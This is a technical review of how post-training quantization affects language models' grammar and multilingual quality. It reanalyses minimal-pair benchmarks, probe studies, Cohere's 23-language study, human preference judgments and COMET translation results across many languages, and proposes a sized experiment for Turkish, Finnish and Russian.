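On RULER, the larger models in each family generally lost less, consistent with the common finding. There were exceptions, such as Qwen2.5-72B, which lost 10 points with GPTQ. Llama-3.1-70B's collapse on ONERULER is a much bigger exception. Weaker self-repair in large models can't fully explain it, because Qwen2.5-72B is slightly larger and lost nothing on ONERULER.

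*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) provides more direct evidence against the common finding. In it, a standard model with 730 million weights lost more accuracy under quantization than one with 194 million, though this compares only two very small models. Training may matter more than size. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) studied models with up to 32 billion weights and found that the harm from quantization depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and on other training settings. If a developer trains its large and small models with different settings, comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

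## Grammar tested by probes and sentence pairs

The experiments on recall and retrieval don't show whether a quantized model makes more grammatical mistakes. To find out, researchers mainly look for grammatical information in the model's activations, compare the probabilities it gives to correct and incorrect sentences, or check the text it writes.

### Probes, sentence pairs and written text

A grammar probe works like the probes Fu and colleagues trained on true and false statements, but it predicts a grammatical property from the activations, such as whether the subject is singular or plural.

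A lower probe score after quantization is hard to interpret. Rounding may have destroyed the grammatical information, or it may only have rearranged the information in a way that a simple classifier misses but the model's later layers can still use. A model that fails a probe for grammatical number may therefore still write "the keys are" correctly.

Minimal pairs test grammar without a classifier. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Because probability also depends on sentence length and word frequency, the two sentences must be nearly the same in both.

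Checking the text a model writes is the closest test to what a user experiences. But two versions of a model write different texts, so nobody can compare them sentence by sentence, and a damaged model might avoid mistakes by writing simpler sentences. Someone also has to find the mistakes. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) mention an automatic checker for generated text in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, but it needs a good parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, for every language.

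### How to score a pair

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. These products are tiny, so researchers work with logarithms. For a correct sentence s⁺ and an incorrect one s⁻, the margin is

margin = ln P(s⁺) − ln P(s⁻)

The model passes if the margin is positive, and its accuracy is the share of pairs it passes.

"The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim" start with the same two words, so the probabilities of those words cancel out. If the model gives "annoy" a probability of 0.37% after "The cats" and "annoys" 0.05%, and gives "Tim" the same probability after either verb, the margin is ln(0.37 / 0.05) = 2.0.

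Russian past-tense verbs agree with their subject in gender. "The girl was reading a book" is *Devochka chitala knigu*, and the masculine form *chital* would be wrong. Suppose the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, cuts *chitala* into *chital* and *a*. The correct and incorrect sentences then start with the same tokens, and they first differ in whether *chital* is followed by the feminine ending or a new word. A model with weak Russian might give the ending a probability of 52.5% and a new word 47.5%. If *knigu* ("book") is equally likely after both forms, the correct sentence's margin in log probability is ln(52.5 / 47.5) = 0.1. A model with better Russian might give the ending 88%, for a margin of 2.0.

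Sentence pairs modeled on English can be invalid in another language because both sentences may be correct. In Turkish, "The boys are walking" can be *Oğlanlar yürüyorlar*, with a plural verb, or *Oğlanlar yürüyor*, with a singular one. In the annotated texts that Jumelet and colleagues used, 84% of plural subjects that came before the verb had a singular verb. An English-style test would count the singular verb as an error and so penalize a model that had learned Turkish well.

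Studies also score sentence pairs differently. Jumelet and colleagues compare the probabilities of whole sentences, while some others compare perplexity, which averages over tokens. Suppose the correct sentence has six tokens and a log-probability of −24, and the incorrect one has five tokens and −22. The incorrect sentence has the higher total, but the correct one has the higher average, at −4.0 per token against −4.4. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), which introduces a Romanian test, warns that comparisons between models depend on how researchers score the sentences.

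### Which choices rounding reverses

If quantization lowers both margins by 0.3, the margin of 2.0 falls to 1.7 and the model still passes, but the margin of 0.1 falls to −0.2 and the model fails.

Rounding errors can also raise a margin, so some failures will turn into passes. If the changes averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a pair with a margin of 0.1 would reverse about 42% of the time, and a pair with a margin of 2.0 about three times in 100,000. Hua and colleagues found a similar contrast between uncertain and confident answers in their tests of social bias.

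Damage should therefore appear first where margins are narrow. Jumelet and colleagues studied what affects the margins of Llama-3-70B, Gemma-3-27B and a set of small monolingual models. Margins were narrower in sentences to which the model assigned a low overall probability, and when a misleading noun stood between subject and verb, like "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are". They were also narrower when the tokenizer split the correct verb form into more pieces than the incorrect one. In the two large models, margins were also narrower for languages with less text on the web.

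Morphologically rich languages such as Turkish and Finnish express more grammar within each word, so tokenizers probably split their words more often. Quantization could therefore reverse more of a model's choices between paired sentences in these languages than in English. This is only a prediction, because Jumelet and colleagues did not test quantized models.

### English probes in four small models

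Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, ran grammar probes on language models before and after quantization. They mainly studied how well a model's activations predicted brain activity, using scans of nine people listening to stories. They used the probes to test whether quantization harms a model's command of language even when those predictions stay accurate. The probes come from FlashHolmes, a collection of about 200 English datasets in five categories.

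The brain experiments covered Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models with up to 14 billion weights. For the probes, Oota and colleagues give scores for quantized copies of only four models, with 1 to 3 billion weights, on 14 of the datasets. Averaged by category, the scores are, in percent:

| Model | Version | Morphology | Syntax | Semantics | Discourse | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Full precision | 85.8 | 66.9 | 77.3 | 66.1 | 67.6 |
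| | AWQ | 85.3 | 66.7 | 77.1 | 66.7 | 67.4 |
| | GPTQ | 86.6 | 67.0 | 77.4 | 66.8 | 67.8 |
| | SmoothQuant | 85.4 | 66.8 | 77.2 | 66.6 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Full precision | 87.0 | 71.8 | 78.4 | 67.3 | 74.3 |
| | AWQ | 86.8 | 71.7 | 78.2 | 67.7 | 74.1 |
| | GPTQ | 87.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 41.8 | 73.9 |
| | SmoothQuant | 86.7 | 71.7 | 78.3 | 66.9 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Full precision | 81.5 | 64.8 | 76.1 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
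| | AWQ | 81.4 | 60.1 | 75.6 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| | GPTQ | 82.8 | 61.5 | 75.4 | 66.8 | 67.5 |
| | SmoothQuant | 81.4 | 60.1 | 75.6 | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Full precision | 77.4 | 64.9 | 72.9 | 65.0 | 73.4 |
| | AWQ | 77.4 | 65.2 | 70.1 | 67.5 | 73.2 |
| | GPTQ | 81.4 | 60.1 | 75.4 | 41.8 | 73.0 |
| | SmoothQuant | 77.4 | 65.2 | 70.1 | 65.0 | 73.3 |

SmoothQuant rounds activations as well as weights. The appendix labels all three quantized copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B as 4-bit, but the SmoothQuant copy is probably 8-bit, because it takes up 2.25 GB, nearly twice as much as the GPTQ copy's 1.15 GB.

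In the Llama scores, syntax changed by at most 0.3 points in either model, and every other category changed by less than one point, except that discourse collapsed with GPTQ. These scores don't support Oota and colleagues' conclusion that compression disproportionately harms discourse, syntax and morphology.

That collapse looks like a clerical error. Both 3B models are reported to drop to an average discourse score of 41.8% under GPTQ, and the three scores behind that average are identical in Llama and Qwen to three decimals. The reported loss of nearly five points in syntax for Qwen2.5-3B under GPTQ also looks doubtful, because all three of its syntax scores are the same as those of the SmoothQuant copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, as are four other scores in the same column. Someone may have copied numbers into the wrong column.

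The remaining evidence for harm to syntax comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lost 3.3 to 4.7 points. Rounding may not be the cause here either. AWQ and SmoothQuant work differently and probably used different numbers of bits, but the copies they produced have exactly the same score on 10 of the 14 datasets. A difference in how the researchers ran the probes on quantized models could have lowered both copies' scores.

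The morphology scores also don't measure knowledge of word forms, because the two datasets behind them are about the depth and length of phrases. FlashHolmes has other morphology tasks, on subject-verb agreement and irregular forms, so Oota and colleagues may have based their conclusion on scores they don't list.

Some probes may be too crude to detect damage. On one discourse dataset, 14 of the 16 versions in the table scored 79.9% or 80.0%. A classifier could get that score by always giving the same answer, if that answer were right 80% of the time. Scores also don't always rise with model size. On a dataset testing which parts of a sentence one can ask about, Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.5%, compared with 70.4% for the 1.5B model.

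### Sentence pairs in other languages

MultiBLiMP covers the most languages, with 128,321 sentence pairs across 101 languages. Jumelet and colleagues took sentences from treebanks (collections of text annotated for grammar) and used a program to replace a verb form with one in the wrong number, person or gender. The program first checked how consistently subjects and verbs agree in each language, which excluded the optional plurals in Turkish. The pairs test only whether the verb or participle agrees with the subject.

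*RuBLiMP* (Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues, 2024) tests Russian in much more depth, with 45 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Besides agreement, these cover wrong word endings, the wrong case after a verb or preposition, and the wrong verbal aspect, which marks whether an action is complete. The sentences come from Wikipedia, news and books, and the researchers removed those that any of 25 models seemed to have been trained on. Twenty linguistics students checked a sample and found about 94% of the pairs sound.

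*BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tests words such as "anymore", which usually need a negation. "She does not drink milk anymore" is correct, but "She drinks milk anymore" isn't. The 12,866 sentence pairs cover 33 languages, with 4,199 pairs in Russian, 813 in Turkish and 400 in Finnish. One Turkish pair starts from *Ahmet hiçbir şey yapmadı* ("Ahmet didn't do anything") and replaces *yapmadı* ("didn't do") with *yaptı* ("did"). The negation is a suffix inside the verb, so the Turkish pairs partly test word forms.

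A larger Turkish test, TurBLiMP, has 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 16 kinds of contrast, according to *TatBLiMP* (2026), which introduces a similar test for Tatar.

### Scores close to 100%

Current models pass nearly all of these pairs in languages with plenty of training text. On MultiBLiMP, Llama-3-8B scored 99.4% in English. It averaged 96.2% across the tenth of languages with the most web text and 77.2% across the 60% with the least. Models can reach high scores early in training. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-weight model on nine languages. A quarter of the way through training, it scored above 90% in each of the six languages they tested with MultiBLiMP.

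BLiMPPI is somewhat harder. On the 28 languages that both tests cover, six models averaged 89.7% on BLiMPPI and 94.4% on MultiBLiMP. English and Russian scores are still close to 100%:

| Model | English | Russian | Turkish | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1 | 98.4 | 92.1 | 92.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.1 | 99.3 | 96.2 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.1 | 97.6 | 87.9 | 79.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1 | 99.6 | 97.8 | 95.0 |

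When a model passes almost every pair, most of its margins are probably wide, and moderate rounding errors won't reverse them, although a score of 99% could still drop sharply. Llama-3.1-8B got only 2 of the 212 English pairs wrong, while Qwen3-8B got 82 of the 400 Finnish pairs wrong and probably passed many others narrowly.

This complicates comparisons between languages. If quantization lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by three points in Finnish and not at all in English, it might have harmed the model's Finnish more, or the English pairs might have been too easy to show the same damage. Recording the margins would help separate these explanations, because a margin has no upper limit. The average margin in English could fall from 6 to 5 while accuracy stayed at 99%.

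Faulty pairs are a smaller problem. They lower the scores, but the original and quantized models are tested on the same pairs, so the difference between their scores is affected much less.

### An experiment for Turkish, Finnish and Russian

No published experiment seems to have run minimal pairs or grammar probes in a morphologically rich language before and after quantization. *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) covers comprehension and reasoning, and notes that the earlier studies it reviews used only English benchmarks. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) reports larger losses in languages where translation quality was already low, but this is only indirect evidence about grammar, because a translation can be inaccurate without containing any wrong word endings.

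The tests already exist, so the missing experiment would mostly require running them. Researchers could take Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, make 4-bit copies with NF4, AWQ and GPTQ, and test every version on the same sentence pairs in English, Russian, Turkish and Finnish. They should use the base models, because Jumelet and colleagues found that further training for chat lowered scores by about three points. An 8-bit copy would be a useful check, because if its scores fell as much as those of the 4-bit copies, the cause would probably be the software or the set-up.

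The number of pairs depends on how many results change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real loss at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

pairs, where d is the share of pairs whose result changes in either direction and δ is the loss. For a loss of one percentage point, δ is 0.01. *Accuracy is not all you need* (2024) reports that about 5% of answers can change on ordinary benchmarks while accuracy stays level. With d at 5%, the experiment needs about 3,900 pairs in each language.

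Showing that one language loses a point more than another takes twice as many pairs in each, because both losses are uncertain:

| Pairs whose result changes | Pairs to detect a one-point loss | Pairs per language to detect a one-point gap between two languages |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,600 | 3,100 |
| 5% | 3,900 | 7,800 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 15,700 |

These are minimums, since pairs built in the same way may change together and so provide less information than independent ones.

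BLiMP, RuBLiMP and TurBLiMP are large enough for English, Russian and Turkish. MultiBLiMP averages about 1,270 pairs per language, enough to detect a loss of about 1.8 points if 5% of results change. With BLiMPPI's 400 Finnish pairs, the smallest detectable loss would be about 3.1 points. Finnish would need more pairs, which Jumelet and colleagues' program could probably supply. It produced 1.4 million pairs before they limited each combination of language, verb type, grammatical feature and word order to 100 pairs.

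The three large tests include different kinds of mistakes, so a comparison between languages should also report separate results for the kinds they share. For example, number agreement could be compared in English and Russian, but in Turkish only with singular subjects.

This would take little computing power, since RuBLiMP's sentences average about 11 words and 3,900 pairs contain fewer than 90,000 words. Having native speakers mark the mistakes in text written by each version would be expensive, but it would show whether reversed pairs correspond to wrong endings that a reader would notice.

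## Benchmarks and human judges across 23 languages

Minimal pairs test grammar alone, but researchers have also run broader tests on quantized models in many languages. The first large comparison was *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024), from Cohere, a company that builds multilingual models. Its main conclusions were that benchmarks severely underestimate the damage people notice, that languages with non-Latin scripts suffer more, and that difficult tasks degrade fastest. The results in its tables support all three less firmly than the abstract suggests.

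### Four models and their quantized copies

Marchisio and colleagues tested two Command models, with 35 and 103 billion weights, and two Aya 23 models, with 8 and 35 billion. For the Command models, they made 8-bit copies, some of which also had rounded activations, and 4-bit copies using GPTQ with group-wise scaling and 128 English calibration passages. They also made a cruder 4-bit copy of the larger Command model, with one scale per column of the weight table. They quantized the Aya models with bitsandbytes, using its 8-bit and NF4 formats.

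Tests of the Command models covered English and nine other languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. Tests of the Aya models covered up to thirteen more, including Turkish, Russian, Czech and Polish. The main tests were machine-translated MMLU, MGSM's school mathematics problems, Belebele's reading questions, and translation into and out of English.

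People judged only the 103B model, in English, French, Spanish, Japanese and Korean. They saw two answers to the same prompt, one from the original model and one from a quantized copy, in random order, and said which they preferred. Each language had 150 complex prompts from Cohere's internal collection and 150 simpler ones from the public Dolly set.

### Losses by task

At 8 bits, rounding only the weights of the Command models cost them 0.2% of their original scores on average. The 8-bit Aya copies even gained slightly. These are the changes at 4 bits outside English, as a percentage of the original score:

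| Test | Command 103B, groups | Command 103B, columns | Command 35B, groups | Aya 35B, NF4 | Aya 8B, NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −1.4 | −4.3 | −2.0 | −2.7 | −3.2 |
| Mathematics | −2.9 | −8.8 | −13.1 | −6.0 | −7.5 |
| Reading questions | – | – | – | −5.9 | −8.5 |
| Translation from English | +0.4 | −1.6 | −1.9 | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| Translation into English | −0.5 | −1.6 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −1.0 |

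The Command models lost far more accuracy on mathematics than on MMLU. The 35B model's mathematics accuracy fell the most, from 49.8% to 43.3%. This is consistent with the formula that Zhou and colleagues fitted to Qwen3 models, in which reasoning was more sensitive to bit width than recall.

The Aya results fit the conclusion about difficult tasks less well. Belebele, which tests comprehension of a short passage, is much easier for these models than mathematics, yet their scores fell about as much on it. Aya 8B lost 14% of its margin above chance on Belebele, compared with 6% on MMLU and 7.5% on mathematics. The difficulty of a task therefore doesn't reliably predict how much quantization lowers scores on it.

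### English and the other languages

Marchisio and colleagues report that English usually degraded less than the average of the other languages. In percentage points, the 4-bit losses were:

| Model | Test | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command 103B, groups | MMLU | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| | Mathematics | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Command 35B, groups | MMLU | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| | Mathematics | 1.3 | 6.5 |
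| Aya 35B, NF4 | MMLU | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| | Mathematics | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| | Reading questions | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Aya 8B, NF4 | MMLU | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| | Mathematics | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| | Reading questions | 3.2 | 5.5 |

In the largest model, English lost more than the other languages on both tests. In the smallest, it lost more on mathematics. The two columns are nearly equal throughout on MMLU.

The mathematics results are noisy because MGSM has only 250 problems per language. If a fifth of the answers changed, the standard error for one language would be almost 3 points. The 35B Command model lost 6.5 points outside English. This loss is probably real because it is an average over five languages, but the difference from English could still be partly due to chance.

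Expressing losses as a percentage of the original score makes noise look larger, especially when that score is low. Quantization lowered Aya 8B's mathematics score from 48.0% to 42.4% in English and from 12.8% to 7.2% in Japanese. Both scores fell by 5.6 points, or 14 problems, which is 12% of the original score in English and 44% in Japanese.

The reading questions provide the best evidence that quantization harms other languages more than English. English lost less accuracy than each of the 21 other languages in Aya 35B, and less than 19 of them in Aya 8B. The gap remains on every scale used to measure the loss. In Aya 35B, for example, English lost 2.5% of its margin above chance, while the other languages lost 8.7% of theirs.

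Among those 21 languages, rich morphology doesn't clearly predict the loss. In Aya 8B, Korean lost the most (10.6 points), followed by Turkish (8.0), and both languages build long words by adding endings. But in Aya 35B, the largest loss was in Vietnamese (6.9 points), which doesn't inflect its words, while Czech, which has many case endings, lost only 3.3.

### Latin and other scripts

The paper's introduction illustrates the effect of script with the crude copy of the 103B model, which used one scale per column and lost 0.7% in Latin-script languages and 1.9% in the others. With group-wise scaling, which most 4-bit methods now use, the losses were 0.4% and 0.7%. The gap was wider in the 35B Command model, which lost 0.4% and 1.5%.

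These averages leave out mathematics, which was available in only five of the nine languages. Including it for those five raises the losses of the 103B model with group-wise scaling to 0.4% for French, German and Spanish, and 1.4% for Japanese and Chinese.

The Latin-script languages in the Command tests are all major western European languages, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of script from the effects of language family and amount of training text. The Aya tests separate these better because their Latin-script group includes Turkish, Vietnamese and Indonesian. On the reading questions, Aya 35B lost 5.7% in the Latin-script languages and 6.3% in the others, while Aya 8B lost 8.1% and 9.1%. Most of the 4-bit results show a small difference in the same direction, but it is smaller than the differences between individual languages with the same script. Mekala and colleagues, who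 tested retrieval from long prompts, found no consistent effect of script.

### The amount of training text

Quantization might harm a language more if it has less training text, because the model has learned it less firmly. To check this, Marchisio and colleagues plotted each language's average loss in the 103B model against the size of its training data. A straight line accounted for 24% of the variation between languages (R-squared of 0.24) in the 8-bit copy and 63% (0.63) in the 4-bit copy with one scale per column.

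Cohere doesn't publish what its models trained on, so the sizes come from mC4, a public collection of web pages. The losses below are for the 4-bit copies and leave out mathematics:

| Language | Text in mC4 (GB) | Change, columns | Change, groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 433 | +0.1% | −0.4% |
| German | 347 | −0.6% | −0.2% |
| French | 318 | −0.8% | +0.1% |
| Japanese | 164 | −1.4% | −0.4% |
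| Italian | 162 | −1.2% | −0.4% |
| Portuguese | 146 | −0.8% | −1.2% |
| Arabic | 57 | −1.0% | −0.8% |
| Chinese | 39 | −2.3% | −0.9% |
| Korean | 26 | −2.9% | −0.6% |

At 8 bits no language changed by more than 0.4%, so the line was fitted mostly to noise. The rise in R-squared from 0.24 to 0.63 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that data size matters more at 4 bits. For the copy with group-wise scaling, R-squared is about 0.40, calculated from the figures in the table. With nine languages, a fit that good would arise by chance about one time in fifteen.

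The sizes are also uncertain, because mC4 holds about a quarter as much Chinese as Portuguese, and a company selling a multilingual model may well have used a different mix. Data size and script are hard to separate too, since three of the four languages without the Latin script have the least text. The fourth, Japanese, has about as much text as Italian and lost about as much in both copies. This suggests that data size matters more than script, but it is only one pair of languages.

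All nine languages shown here are among the world's major written languages, so the plot doesn't cover languages with very little text. Marchisio and colleagues expect larger losses in languages that are rare or absent in the training data.

### Answers in the wrong language

Quantization might also make a model slip into another language. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) calls this language confusion and presents a benchmark for it in 15 languages. A model may answer an Arabic question entirely in English, switch language after a few lines, or insert a single foreign word into a sentence. In one example, a Korean answer from the 35B Command model contains the English word "would".

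Their main measure is the line-level pass rate:

pass rate = answers with every line in the right language / all answers

A language-identification program checks the language of each line. In half of the benchmark's settings, the user writes in the language they want the answer in. In the other half, the prompt is in English and asks for an answer in another language, such as Turkish.

In 15 Chinese answers, the switches to English happened at points where the program was choosing among 3.6 candidate tokens on average, compared with 1.6 elsewhere. Rounding tends to change close choices, so it could plausibly affect these switches.

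The results show hardly any effect. In the first run, the 4-bit copy of the 103B model passed on 91% of Indonesian prompts, compared with 97% for the original, and the benchmark's developers concluded that harm begins at 4 bits. When they repeated the test five times, the 4-bit copy averaged 97.8% in Indonesian and the original 96.6%. Single foreign words inside otherwise correct lines didn't become more common either.

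One test used English prompts that asked for an answer in another language. An answer passed if it was in the right language, even if it was wrong or ungrammatical. The 103B model's pass rate fell from 91.5% to 90.5% after quantization with group-wise scaling, but rose to 92.8% with the cruder method of one scale per column. This higher pass rate doesn't show that quality improved, because the model quantized with the cruder method did much worse on mathematics.

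### What the human judges preferred

The abstract sets a 1.7% drop for Japanese on automatic tests against a 16.0% drop according to human judges. The two percentages measure different things. The first is an average change in benchmark scores. The second comes from the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judges preferred the quantized copy:

relative change = (win rate − 50) / 50

The Japanese win rate was 42%, so the change is −16%. This figure reflects how often judges preferred the quantized answers, not how much worse those answers were. If every quantized answer were very slightly worse and the judges always noticed, the win rate would be zero and the change −100%.

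The same benchmark results can produce both kinds of figure. In the earlier example of 60 lost and 50 gained answers, accuracy fell by one point. But of the 110 questions that only one version answered correctly, the quantized model got 50, or 45%, which is a change of −9% on the scale used for the human judges. Marchisio and colleagues encouraged their judges to avoid ties, so the human figures are closer to the second calculation.

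The 1.7% loss in Japanese also depends on the choice of tests. Most of it comes from mathematics, where the score fell from 63.0% to 58.0%. Without mathematics, the loss is 0.4%.

GPT-4 and a reward model, which is a model trained to predict human preferences, judged the same answers as the people. These are the changes for the 103B model with group-wise 4-bit scaling, in percent:

| Judge | Prompts | French | Spanish | Japanese | Korean | English |
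|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Complex | −16.6 | −4.6 | −16.0 | −4.6 | −7.4 |
| GPT-4 | Complex | −10.5 | −16.6 | −15.3 | −5.8 | – |
| Reward model | Complex | −17.0 | +2.0 | 0.0 | −15.6 | – |
| People | Simpler | −9.4 | −1.4 | +2.6 | −8.0 | −10.0 |
| GPT-4 | Simpler | −7.4 | −4.0 | −15.3 | −11.3 | – |
| Reward model | Simpler | −2.7 | +4.7 | −15.3 | −5.3 | – |

On the complex prompts, the average outside English was −12.1% when GPT-4 was the judge and −10.5% when people were. GPT-4 used the same scale and prompts as the people and found about as much damage. The large contrast in the abstract therefore comes mostly from comparing a win rate with a benchmark score, and hard open-ended prompts with standard tests, and much less from comparing human judges with automatic ones.

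The figures for single languages are too noisy to rank the languages. If two models are equally good, the win rate over 150 prompts has a standard error of about 4 points, which the formula doubles to 8 points of relative change. The French and Japanese results on complex prompts are about two standard errors from zero and are the two largest changes among 30 human comparisons. One or two comparisons out of 30 should reach that size by chance. Other results look like noise. On the complex prompts, Korean judges disliked the 8-bit copy (−12.0%) more than the 4-bit one, and Japanese judges preferred the 8-bit copy to the original on both sets of prompts.

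The human results don't support the conclusion about scripts. On the complex prompts, the average loss was 10.6% for French and Spanish and 10.3% for Japanese and Korean. On the simpler prompts, French and Spanish lost more than Japanese and Korean, and English lost the most.

Across all five languages and both sets of prompts, though, people preferred the original to the 4-bit copy, which won about 46% of 1,500 comparisons, almost three standard errors below half. Some prompts are translations of each other, so the true uncertainty is a little larger. The 8-bit copy with unrounded activations won 49%, which is compatible with no difference. So a 4-bit copy with small benchmark losses can still write answers that people like slightly less, in English as well as in other languages.

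### Human judgements since 2024

No later study seems to have repeated this comparison in several languages. *QuantiBias* (2026), a test of bias in quantized models, covers several languages, but a person checked only 80 of the answers, all in English.

The closest later work covers only Nigerian Pidgin. Nwogo, Ihianle and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Based Adaptive Learning Platform for Multilingual and Low-Resource Educational Contexts*, further trained a small Llama model on the language and asked 18 native speakers to rate answers to 14 science questions from its 4-, 5- and 8-bit versions. The speakers found the 8-bit version the most natural. The 4-bit version often repeated itself, mixed in standard English and read like a direct translation.

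Automatic scores barely differed between these copies. Similarity in meaning to GPT-4o's answers was 0.852 at 4 bits and 0.859 at 8, and perplexity was even better for the 4-bit copy. This is consistent with people noticing damage that automatic scores miss, and line-by-line checks can overlook errors such as the mixing of languages. But the test had only 14 questions. Nwogo and colleagues also had no 16-bit copy for comparison, so some of the faults at 4 bits may come from the original model.

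Work on translation supports the narrower point that some automatic measures miss losses that others detect. Gowda (2026), in *Quantize, Qualify, Rerank*, compared a 4-bit copy of Google's Gemma-3-12B with the original on 1,121 passages, translating from Czech to German and from English to Chinese and Egyptian Arabic. Gowda drew 4,000 random samples from these passages and counted how often each measure scored the original higher. COMET22, a widely used measure, scored it higher in 59% of the samples, which is close to chance. MetricX-24-XXL, whose scores had agreed well with professional translators' judgments in an earlier evaluation, scored it higher in nearly all of them. Nobody judged these translations by hand, so it is unknown whether a reader would notice the difference.

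A new human comparison would have to be much larger than the first. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 46% win rate in one language, it would need about 1,200 prompts, eight times as many as in each set that Cohere's judges saw. Detecting a difference between a 46% win rate in one language and a 50% win rate in another would take about 2,450 prompts in each.

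## Translation in 55 languages, and tests in Turkish and Bangla

Cohere's tests suggest that quantization harms some languages more than others, but they don't show whether grammar is the reason. Morphologically rich languages often differ from English in other ways. Many have less text on the web, some use other scripts, tokenizers split their words into more pieces, and models start from lower scores in them. If Malayalam loses more than French, any of these differences could be the cause. Isolating the effect of morphology requires comparing languages that are otherwise similar.

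*The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, by Benjamin Marie and Atsushi Fujita, covers the most languages. They quantized Qwen3 (at 1.7, 8 and 32 billion weights), Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. Every version translated the WMT24++ test set, which contains literature, news, social media posts and speech, from English into 55 languages and back. At 4 bits, they used AWQ, NF4, the GGUF format Q4_K_M, and AutoRound, which uses sample text to learn whether to round each weight up or down. At 2 bits, they used only GGUF and AutoRound.

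### COMET and wrong word endings

Marie and Fujita measured quality with COMET, a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation. It takes the source sentence, the model's translation and a human reference translation, and outputs a score, here on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. This is the measure on which the original and the 4-bit copy scored almost the same in Gowda's experiment.

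COMET scores are reliable only for comparing systems on the same language pair. A score of 78 for Polish may not mean the same quality as 78 for French, and a one-point loss may not mean the same harm in both. COMET can also give high scores to text that isn't a translation, such as a passage left in the source language. According to Slator's *Google, Unbabel Expand Key AI Translation Benchmark to 55 Languages with WMT24++*, the test set's developers warn that automatic measures are largely untested in most of these languages.

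A wrong case ending may barely lower a COMET score. The Polish for "I see a cat" is *Widzę kota*. The incorrect *Widzę kot* leaves the noun in its dictionary form, but it differs by only one letter and is easy to understand. COMET has no separate penalty for such a mistake. Even if every wrong ending lowered a sentence's score by 3 points, and quantization added one to every twentieth sentence, the average would fall by only 0.15 points.

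Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė, Bergmanis and Pinnis (2025), in *Localizing AI*, provide some indirect evidence. They used the same version of COMET to score models' translations from English into Latvian, and had native-speaking linguists mark mistakes in the models' Latvian answers to ten open questions. GPT-4o scored 91 on translation, and a 4-bit copy of Google's Gemma-2-27B scored 88. The linguists found 1.5 ungrammatical or wrongly inflected words per 100 in GPT-4o's answers and 4.1 in Gemma's. So a model that scores three COMET points lower can make nearly three times as many grammatical mistakes, although the translations and the answers were different texts. Nobody counted the full-precision Gemma's mistakes, so we don't know how many of the 4-bit copy's mistakes quantization caused.

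### Losses in six languages

Marie and Fujita's tables give scores for six languages. These are some of the changes in COMET points:

| Model and direction | Format | French | Japanese | Polish | Bengali | Malayalam | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, into English | NF4 | −0.3 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −7.7 | −9.7 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, into English | NF4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
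| Llama-3.3-70B, into English | NF4 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −4.4 | −2.8 | −6.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, from English | NF4 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −2.1 | −2.8 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, into English | GGUF 2-bit | −1.2 | −1.7 | −1.8 | −2.3 | −2.7 | −10.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, from English | GGUF 2-bit | −1.6 | −2.0 | −6.1 | −16.2 | −17.3 | −4.3 |

Translation from Bengali into English lost 7.7 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.6 in Qwen3-8B, with the same format and test. Training probably explains the difference, because Qwen3 officially supports Bengali and Malayalam and Llama 3.1 supports neither. Bengali grammar can't explain it, since both models translated the same language.

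The harm also depends on the quantization method. Llama-3.3-70B lost 6.2 points on Zulu with NF4, but only 0.2 to 0.6 points with the other three 4-bit methods. Mekala and colleagues similarly found that NF4 harmed the closely related Llama-3.1-70B far more in other languages than in English. But Qwen3-32B lost at most 0.3 points with NF4 when translating from the six languages into English.

Marie and Fujita also describe a strong pattern in which languages with lower original scores lose more. The last row of the table fits this only partly. Qwen3-8B's original scores were close in Polish (78.6) and Bengali (76.1), but Bengali lost more than twice as much. Zulu had the lowest original score, 42.0, but lost only 4.3 points, probably because the original translations were already poor. Qwen3-1.7B's Zulu score even rose from 27.3 to 31.2 at 2 bits, so scores this low are a poor guide to quality.

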